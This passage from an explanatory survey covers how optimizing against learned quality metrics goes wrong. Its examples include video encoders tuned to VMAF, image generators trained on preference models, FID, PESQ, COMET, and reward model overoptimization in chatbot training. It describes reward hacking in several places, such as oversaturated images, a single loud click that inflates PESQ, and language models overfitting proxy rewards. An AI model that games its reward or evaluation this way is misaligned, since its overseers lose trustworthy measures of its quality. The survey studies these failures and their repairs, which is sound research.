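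The new grain can look right to viewers, but its specks are in different places. In the window of grass, suppose grain accounts for 2 of the original's variance of 18. If the encoder removes the grain and adds nothing back, VIF is 0.68. If it adds new grain of the same strength, VIF falls to 0.54, because the formula treats the new specks as noise. Squared error also gets worse, rising from 2 to 4. An encoder tuned for either score would leave the grain out, so the film would look smoother than the director made it.

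According to Fora Soft, Netflix advises users to turn off grain synthesis when they compute VMAF. This removes the unfair penalty but creates a blind spot, because the score no longer reflects the grain. An encoder could add grain that is far too coarse, or none at all, and get the same score.

It also separates the scored video from the one people watch, which makes banding harder to measure. *Film Grain Synthesis with Debanding Feature* (Norkin, 2026) explains that removing grain before compression makes banding more pronounced, since grain breaks up the edges of the bands. Adding grain afterward doesn't always hide the bands. Norkin proposes three changes to the synthesis that hide them better and need little computation. A banding detector can't measure the benefit of any of these changes when synthesis is switched off.

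### VMAF v1

The models Netflix released in June 2026 address several of these problems. VMAF v1 detects banding with CAMBI and color faults with an adapted version of SpEED-QA, an existing metric. It measures impairment with the half of the original detail metric that the older models left out. Bampis and colleagues say that NEG is the default in order to preserve creative intent.

The missing impairment measure had affected the choice of resolution. When bits are scarce, a streaming service can send a high-resolution video with heavy compression damage or a lower-resolution one that looks softer but cleaner. Bampis and colleagues found that the older VMAF tended to score high resolution better even at bitrates too low for it, which they attribute partly to the limits of DLM. As a result, viewers got distracting blocks where they might have preferred a little blur.

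VMAF v1 also handles viewing distance differently. The older phone model converted the television score using a fixed curve fitted to ratings. As long as that curve rises, it can't change which of two encodes ranks higher, so tuning for phones was the same as tuning for televisions. VMAF v1 builds the distance into its measurements. A fault that is invisible on a phone can stop counting while a larger one still counts, so a different encode can score higher on each screen.

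How much each repair helps depends on how optimizers respond to it. The new impairment term targets the kind of damage that Fingscheidt and colleagues produced, but they published four months before v1 appeared and worked with the older NEG model. Repeating their experiment on v1 would show whether the lines and checkerboards still raise the score. The color term removes a complete blind spot, but it will offer little protection if its weight in the regression is small. Making NEG the default stops added contrast from raising the score without limit, but it also lowers the score for changes that viewers may like.

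Some gaps remain in v1. The published summary of its changes lists nothing for film grain, and Netflix acknowledges that the variants for video at 50 or 60 frames per second don't yet capture everything people see at those rates. Fora Soft notes that users should ideally convert 8-bit video to 10-bit before computing the score, so that the score reflects banding.

VMAF still combines the scores of individual frames, usually by averaging them, and an average can hide a short but severe drop in quality. Fora Soft gives an example of ten frames, seven with scores around 95 and three around 30. Their average is 75.5, while the harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence, is 57.5. An encoder tuned for the average can raise its score by taking bits from a difficult scene and spreading them over easy ones, even if viewers mainly remember the scene that got worse.

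### Old scores and new sharpening

As of November 2026, FFmpeg, the standard free tool for processing video, still defaults to the VMAF model that preceded v1, so its users don't benefit from the repair unless they choose the new model. The old model counts the full gain from enhancement. Many companies also have years of old scores. Netflix calibrated v1 to the old scale, but Fora Soft advises against mixing scores from the two versions in one comparison, so companies that switch would need to score their old videos again.

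Encoder developers are still tuning for the old behavior. In 2026 the developers of SVT-AV1, another open-source AV1 encoder, merged their own VMAF mode. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* describes its methods, which include sharpening the brightness channel by an amount that depends on the picture and its noise. The mode uses fixed rules based on what its developers know about VMAF, and never calculates a VMAF score while encoding, so it is much faster than a search.

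This also means the mode can't adapt when the metric changes. Under the old default model, its sharpening can raise the score, as libaom's did in Li's memo. Under v1, with the enhancement limits on, the same sharpening could lower the score, as it did when Li applied NEG to the libaom encode. A user who chose the mode because of an FFmpeg score would get the same sharpened video whichever model is used to score it.

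## Image generators trained to please models of human preference

Text-to-image generation has no original image to compare the output with, so the reward model has to score each picture using only the picture and the prompt.

Reward tuning comes after a generator has learned from captioned pictures. The generator still makes mistakes at that stage, and *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones, including wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and unattractive style. Tuning is supposed to reduce these mistakes by making the generator more likely to produce pictures people prefer.

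### What the judges learned from

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the LAION aesthetics predictor, the simplest of the common judges, as a reward. The predictor computes a weighted sum of a picture's CLIP features, with weights fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it gives high scores to the same mixture of features whether the user asked for an oil painting or a passport photo.

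ImageReward does use the prompt. Xu and colleagues hired annotators to rank 4 to 9 generated pictures for each of 8,878 real user prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. They trained a network on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On held-out prompts, it predicted 65% of the human choices, compared with 57% for the aesthetics predictor and 55% for plain CLIP. Two annotators also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time.

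PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between two generated pictures for the same prompt. Recent experiments mostly use HPS version 2 or 2.1.

All three preference models therefore learned from pictures made by ordinary, untuned generators. If the more vivid of two such pictures is usually the better one, a judge can learn that vivid colors are good. It will learn that colors can be too vivid only if people also rejected some pictures for that reason, and untuned generators probably make few such pictures.

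### Two ways to raise a reward

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which take several dozen denoising steps to make a picture. Both kinds of tuning try to raise the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $c$ is a prompt, $x_0$ is the finished picture and $r$ is the judge's score.

The direct method follows the gradient of the score back through the judge and into the generator. Xu and colleagues' version, ReFL, stops the generator at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished picture from there, and scores the prediction. It uses late steps because the scores clearly separate good pictures from bad ones only after about 30 of the 40 steps. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), instead scores the finished picture and follows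 the gradient back through the last few steps. Going back through all 50 steps made the gradients explode, and using only the last step gave the best results for the computing power used.

Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, uses reinforcement learning instead. It treats each denoising step as a decision with some randomness in it. The update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

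Here $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is the probability of the step the generator took from the noisier picture $x_t$ to the cleaner one $x_{t-1}$. If the finished picture scores well, training makes every step that led to it more likely.

Many newer systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), including Flow-GRPO, which applies it to flow-matching generators, close relatives of diffusion models. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the gaps between the scores were a hundred times smaller, the results would be the same. So when the pictures for a prompt are about equally good, the judge's small errors can change the generator as much as a real difference in quality would.

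Using the direct method, Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetics score over 200 times faster than DDPO did. But like the pixel searches that easily misled LPIPS, this method calculates exactly which changes affect the judge's score. Another team has suggested that this makes direct methods more prone to exploiting the judge than reinforcement learning, which has to find an exploit by chance before it can reinforce it.

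### The first signs of overoptimization

Clark and colleagues saw overoptimization in their first experiment. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetics predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator kept producing nearly the same high-scoring picture. Tuning on HPS made pictures more colorful and less photorealistic. In a larger run, a generator tuned on three judges at once sometimes added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple style.

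That larger run also brought real improvements. The tuned generator almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when asked to, while the original did so less than half the time.

In another experiment, they prompted the generator for a mouse but rewarded it for pictures that an object-recognition network would label "cat". The generator drew mouse-shaped animals with cat-like textures rather than cats, and the textures were enough to change the label.

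Clark and colleagues took the repeated pictures as a sign of faults in the reward, but *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that this kind of collapse is unavoidable when the only goal is to maximize the average reward. If a perfect judge of single pictures scored three of them 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, a generator that always made the first would average 0.90, and any mixture would average less. The proof explains the loss of variety, but not lurid colors or extra limbs. People dislike those in a single picture too, so they do come from faults in the judge.

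### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied these faults more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of codes instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with four rewards:

- HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture
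- ORM, a language model with image input that was fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Eight judges, including the ones used as training rewards, scored the images during training. The scores that rose were mostly those of the training reward and similar judges. Training on the detector or ORM raised those scores but lowered the scores for human preference and aesthetics. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetics scores but lowered the scores for getting the right objects in the right places. PickScore showed no consistent trend under any reward. The HPS run's scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200.

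Training with HPS produced images with striking, oversaturated colors and unrealistic scenes. Training with the detector or ORM produced simple scenes with one or two easily detected objects, but these images were less varied and less realistic. Adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the oversaturated colors, since most of the gain still came from HPS.

Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this reward hacking, but their figures suggest that it is mostly a blind spot. On EvalAlign, which scores how true to life a picture is, the smaller Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards. The score should have dropped if the rewards had favored malformed objects, but it barely changed, so training seems to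 have left the problem about as bad as it was. The rewards did wrongly favor the oversaturated colors.

### Testing the judges on malformed objects

To check the judges directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair generated from a single prompt. People had labeled one picture in each pair as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A judge gets one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

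| Judge | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

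A judge guessing at random on 202 pairs would usually score within about 7 points of 50%, so HPS and DeQA can't be distinguished from guessing. For one prompt, a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS scored the flawed picture higher (0.290) than the clean one (0.227).

The judges that gave mostly tied scores have a different weakness. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a toaster with a warped corner as a toaster. When its scores differed, it scored the unflawed picture higher in 46 of 59 pairs. MANIQA and the aesthetics predictor never tied, and they scored the flawed picture higher in about 60% of pairs. That is too often to be luck, though the reason might be that the flawed pictures were more colorful or detailed.

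ImageReward, which none of the four training runs used, did best among the existing judges. This may be because its annotators rated each picture's fidelity, including whether bodies were malformed, before ranking the pictures.

### A judge for artifacts

ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own addition. They took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing model that reads images and text, and asked it whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of "yes" and "no" together:

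$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues improved only the question they gave the model, without changing its weights. A program tried a question on about 200 labeled pictures, collected the mistakes, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept the best ones for the next round. The question began as one short sentence and ended as a list of things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic style. They don't say whether the 202 pairs were separate from the pictures used for this tuning, so the 80% may be somewhat too high.

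They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and trained again. The next table gives the results for the smaller Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark that tests whether a generator can apply general knowledge, for instance by drawing mooncakes when asked for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. Before any reward training, the model scored 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics.

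| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

Realism and the match with the prompt improved in every case. Aesthetics scores fell only where HPS was part of the reward, which fits the idea that optimizing for HPS had raised them partly by exaggerating color.

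Even without ArtifactReward, training on any of the four flawed rewards was better than no training by this measure. That wasn't always true for the larger Janus-Pro, where training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661.

Models, not people, scored all of these pictures. GPT-4o scores WISE, and two fine-tuned language models score LMM4LMM, where most of the gains were small. EvalAlign also uses a model, and training with ArtifactReward raised the smaller generator's scores on it from about 0.77 to between 0.88 and 0.93. ArtifactReward is itself a language model with image input, so it may miss the same faults as the models that score the benchmarks. If they all miss six-fingered hands, the training can't remove that fault and the benchmark scores won't show it. People labeled the 202 pairs, but those pairs test the judge, not the generators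 trained on it.

### Adding rewards together

A common fix for image generators, as for chatbots, is to use several judges at once, most simply by taking a weighted sum of their scores. The weights are hard to choose because the scores have different scales. Clark and colleagues tried a few settings, looked at the resulting pictures, and chose weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPS and 0.05 for the aesthetics predictor.

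Training on a sum of scores helps if one judge penalizes what another wrongly rewards, as squared error did for the codecs trained on NEG. But it can't fix a fault that all the judges miss, and if one score is easier to raise than the others, training will mostly raise that one. Hong and colleagues saw both problems when they combined HPS with the detector.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that weighted sums also fail because some prompts allow higher scores than others. Suppose a picture of a gray pebble can score at most 0.80 without exploiting the reward model, while a sunset can reach 0.95. Training toward one high target for all prompts keeps trying to raise the pebble's score past 0.80, which only exploits can do. Ba and colleagues blame the constant from which the usual loss subtracts the reward. But that constant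 has no effect on the gradient, so the problem must be that the loss never stops pushing the score up.

Their method gives each prompt its own stopping point. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures per prompt, and several judges score them. A picture stays on the target list if no other picture scores at least as well with every judge and better with at least one. With two judges and scores of (0.8, 0.6), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5), the first two pictures stay and the third is dropped. Training then moves the generator's weaker pictures toward the listed scores, using optimal transport to pair pictures with targets so that the total movement is as small as possible.

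Ba and colleagues also remove judges that push the generator toward collapse. They began with four, which predicted human choices with 60% (CLIP), 73% (HPS), 88% (ICT) and 88% (HP) accuracy. ICT and one of the two datasets behind these figures came from the same team's earlier work. At intervals during training, GPT-4o checks the generator's pictures for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. In the main experiment only ICT and HP remained, and training continued with targets taken from the generator's own latest pictures.

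This study did include human raters, ten people who compared pictures for 300 prompts on both visual appeal and match with the prompt. They preferred the new method's pictures to the original generator's 76% of the time, to those from a generator trained on a weighted sum of all four judges 80% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. These results suggest that training on HP alone worked better than training on the weighted sum, although the raters didn't compare the two directly. If it did, adding two weak judges and one strong one to HP made the pictures worse.

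The new method raised a picture's scores from all four judges in only 17% of cases, compared with about 14% for the best alternative. If the judges scored at random and independently, all four scores would rise 6% of the time. The judges' disagreements are therefore still far from resolved.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

Another group of repairs keeps the judge and restricts the generator. Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *GARDO* (2025) writes the objective as

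$$J_\beta=\mathbb{E}\left[R\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the judge's score, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned generator's distribution $\pi_\theta$ is from the starting one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible generator under this objective makes picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

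$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model makes the three pictures with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model makes them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, so most of the variety remains. With $\beta=0.001$, it makes the first picture almost every time.

Under the formula, a picture that was a million times rarer than another needs a score higher by $\beta\ln(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$, to become equally common. The same margin applies whether the rare picture is an exploit or a real improvement that the starting model almost never made. A strong penalty therefore slows all learning, while a weak one allows exploits that raise the score enough. *GARDO* tries to avoid this conflict. In its example, training with Flow-GRPO against a program that checks the text in a picture raised the score but made the pictures worse.

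Xu and colleagues limited the generator's drift in another way, by continuing to train it on ordinary captioned pictures alongside the reward. Clark and colleagues tried the drift penalty and early stopping but got the best results by scaling down the change after training. Because they had trained only LoRA's added weights, they could multiply these by a number below 1 to blend the old and new generators. A user can adjust this number, but someone has to look at the pictures to choose it.

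In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, stopping early, at step 1,200, would have avoided the collapse, but the scores for correct composition had already dropped by then. Ba and colleagues object that early stopping doesn't remove the cause. It can only help if the pictures really improve at first, as they did in Clark and colleagues' animal experiment. Ba and colleagues compared their method with the best saved version of each competing method, so its advantage isn't just because the others trained too long.

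*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the judge without retraining it. It takes gradients from a version of the reward that changes little when the picture or the judge's weights change slightly, so narrow spikes in the score have less influence on training. E-LPIPS used a similar idea. In the paper's example, ordinary training raised HPS 2.1 but lowered the other scores and the visual quality, while training on the smoothed judge raised every score. Smoothing should help against finely tuned patterns, but it probably helps less against oversaturated color, because HPS rewards it across a wide range of pictures.

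Other researchers attribute the problem to the training procedure. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that applying the same reward to many consecutive denoising steps encourages repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one paper that attributes the problem to how the generator draws its samples. It also describes GDRO, which trains only on images made in advance so that the generator can't keep building on its latest exploits. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards at intermediate steps to reduce dependence on the final score, but as of August 2026 it still describes the problem as unresolved.

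### A critic that keeps learning

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps retraining the judge against the generator, much as developers do with the discriminators they add to autoencoders, so an exploit that worked earlier can stop working.

The paper compares this method with Flow-GRPO, which uses a fixed reward. The two scored similarly on the rewards themselves, but the critic's version won 70% of comparisons for image quality with PickScore as the reward, and 85.3% for aesthetics with the text-reading reward. Better-looking pictures at about the same score are good evidence that the fixed reward had failed to penalize visible faults. Some bias remained, and training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality somewhat.

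The critic can also use DINO's general visual features, which worked well in super-resolution, instead of a preference model. The paper found these features a more reliable guide. But this critic mainly learns what good reference pictures look like, so it can give a high score to a realistic picture of the wrong thing. Developers still need a separate reward for matching the prompt.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

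Unlike these rewards, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the main metric for ranking image generators at the time.

To compute it, researchers usually feed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated pictures through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a dataset called ImageNet. Each picture becomes a list of 2,048 features. FID treats each set as a Gaussian distribution and measures the distance between the two:

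$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the trace term is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If that feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real pictures, and 0.5 and 0.8 in the generated ones, FID is $0.25+0.04=0.29$. If a generator keeps producing similar pictures, their features have too small a spread, which makes the score worse.

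FID's weakness is in its features, which come from Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the network responds to other things in a portrait. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face, in places where the network detected seat belts, bow ties or graduation caps.

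They then lowered FID without changing any pictures. They generated 250,000 pictures with StyleGAN2, a well-known generator, optimized a weight for each picture to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 pictures according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces, and by 42% to 72% across five kinds of pictures, which would normally count as a major improvement. Yet the selected pictures didn't look clearly better, and visible faults were about as common in pictures with high weights as in those with low weights. Measured with CLIP's features, the distance for faces fell by only 4%. The selection had mostly matched how often objects such as seat belts appear in the real pictures.

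This can also happen by accident. The generator Projected FastGAN learned from a discriminator built on a network trained on ImageNet. Its FID for faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were much more distorted, and people in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2's. The distance computed with CLIP features was lower for StyleGAN2, which matched that preference. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for spotting failed training runs and for comparing settings of one system. It becomes unreliable for comparing very different systems.

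Studies with human raters have since found larger disagreements. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models by hand, and FID's rank correlation with their ranking was 0.09. ImageReward's was 1.00, but they had also built ImageReward, and six models is a very small sample.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 judgments of whether pictures from 41 generators were real or fake. The generators that fooled people most often were usually diffusion models, except on faces, where they were about level with adversarially trained generators. But FID often ranked the adversarially trained ones higher. They found that the difference didn't arise from FID rewarding greater variety, which people can't judge from single pictures. Replacing Inception-V3 in FID with DINOv2,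 a newer version of DINO trained without category labels, brought the ranking much closer to people's.

The comparison between the two sets of features isn't entirely even, because for each generator, Stein and colleagues used the saved version and settings with the lowest FID. That choice favors versions whose FID overstates the quality of their pictures, and nobody had selected them for their DINOv2 distance. DINOv2's advantage may therefore shrink once developers choose generators by it.

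## The same tests on judges of speech, translation and chat answers

The most widely used automatic metric for speech is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts the opinion score listeners would give the processed version. The International Telecommunication Union standardized PESQ in 2001 for telephone systems and later replaced it with POLQA, but it remains the usual metric for speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from recordings.

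### A network trained on PESQ

De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested what happens when PESQ is also the training target. They trained one network design on noisy speech with different objectives, including minimizing squared error and maximizing PESQ. In the table, the signal-to-distortion ratio is roughly the audio equivalent of PSNR, and the last column is a speech recognizer's word error rate.

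| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 8.5% |

A PESQ score of 3.82 would have been state of the art on this test set. But when ten audio experts rated ten clips blind, they liked the squared-error network best and the PESQ network least, below even the unprocessed noisy recording, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. The speech recognizer made about as many mistakes on the PESQ network's output as on the noisy input, so the words themselves were preserved.

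A third network had to maximize PESQ and distortion at the same time, which pushed it toward distortions that PESQ doesn't penalize. It learned to start each recording with a click so loud that the rest became inaudible. The researchers then added only a click to the noisy recordings, by overwriting the first sample of each with the value 666. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have placed fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

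The trick works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings, using the sum of the squared samples. If a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with an average squared value of 0.01, that sum is 480. The click adds 666², or about 443,600, so the measured power is over 900 times too high. PESQ therefore turns the whole recording down by a factor of about 30 and greatly underestimates the noise. It doesn't measure the click itself because it multiplies the very first sample by zero when it cuts the sound into overlapping windows. Estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples stops the trick, and the repaired metric still correlates at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. But the network trained on PESQ alone exploited a different loophole.

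The researchers also altered six recordings sample by sample, much as the pixel searches altered photographs. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The search used a differentiable approximation of PESQ, and on some recordings the real PESQ score eventually fell while the approximation's score kept improving.

### Translations chosen by a learned metric

Anyone who plays the PESQ network's output will notice the whine. A wrong date in a fluent translation is easier to miss.

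Translation metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. COMET compares a translation with the source sentence and a human reference translation. Developers can also use it to choose what a translation system outputs, by a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system produces a set $C$ of candidate translations of a sentence $x$, each candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference for the others, and the one with the best average score wins:

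$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

Here $u$ is the metric.

Even without any training, this selection exposed COMET's weakness with numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose among 100 candidate translations of each sentence, between English and German. One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band, and another misspelled the name of Algeria's president. Genuine errors affected 7.2% of numbers with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later one, compared with 4.4% for BLEU and 4.6% for chrF++, older metrics that count matching words or letters.

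An earlier test, which swapped a number in correct human translations, had missed this because COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a small reward for smoother phrasing can outweigh a small penalty for a wrong year. Color was outweighed in the same way in the codec example when its weight was small. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on extra examples with wrong numbers and names. On a score for matching numbers, German-to-English translations then rose from 90.3 to 92.7, close to the human reference's 93.2, but English-to-German translations rose only from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 93.5 for the reference.

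In a larger study, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidate translations per passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with various metrics. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word each time. Translations selected with a single learned metric were generally no better than the baseline. In four cases raters found them significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored them significantly better.

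In one source sentence, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Two of the leading metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It reads well, and each metric also gave a high score to the other's choice. As in this example, selecting translations with one metric tended to improve fluency in widely used languages and reduce accuracy in most of the six language pairs.

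The word-matching metrics, by contrast, gave lower scores to translations that MetricX or COMET-type metrics had selected, much as PSNR and SSIM fell when a network exploited LPIPS. But word-matching metrics are themselves poor measures of quality. For Chinese-to-English translation, chrF's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.04, compared with 0.25 for MetricX.

When Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, people rated the translations significantly better than the baseline. Earlier studies had found that single metrics helped too. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that translation models have since become so fluent that a single metric has less to improve, and its mistakes now outweigh its help. The JPEG preprocessing networks that started from undamaged photographs probably did badly for the same reason. Only one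 person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters don't distort the comparison.

A metric can also become unreliable even when no one uses it to select outputs. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), filtering the training data with a metric was enough to distort the scores of related metrics. The organizers of WMT, the main annual translation contest, used automatic metrics for their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that it might favor systems that select their outputs by a metric, and said that human ratings would replace it. However, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different human rating procedures put the same systems in different orders, and that qualified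 annotators with enough time could distinguish systems more finely.

### The true score rises, then falls

Tracking overoptimization in a chatbot from start to finish would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

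The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-$n$ selection, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, and for reinforcement learning (RL), the gold score's gain followed

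$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The formulas peak where their derivatives are zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is gone at $d=5$. Since the divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates, but losing the whole gain would take almost 200 billion. It is therefore hard to lose the whole gain by sampling too many candidates, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving further from its starting point with every step. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using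 data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between the two scores arises because optimization favors answers that the proxy happens to overrate, as with codecs tuned to a metric. But if the proxy's errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, true quality keeps rising with the score, just more slowly, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the optimized answers stop resembling those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also see a similarity to the theorem on objectives that leave out an attribute.

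Larger proxies and more training data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from that model. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

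The formula also suggests that developers could raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$ if they split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh data before each one. This prediction assumes that every round has the same coefficients and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

### Later measurements

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's choices as the true score and found that the same formula also fits these methods (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

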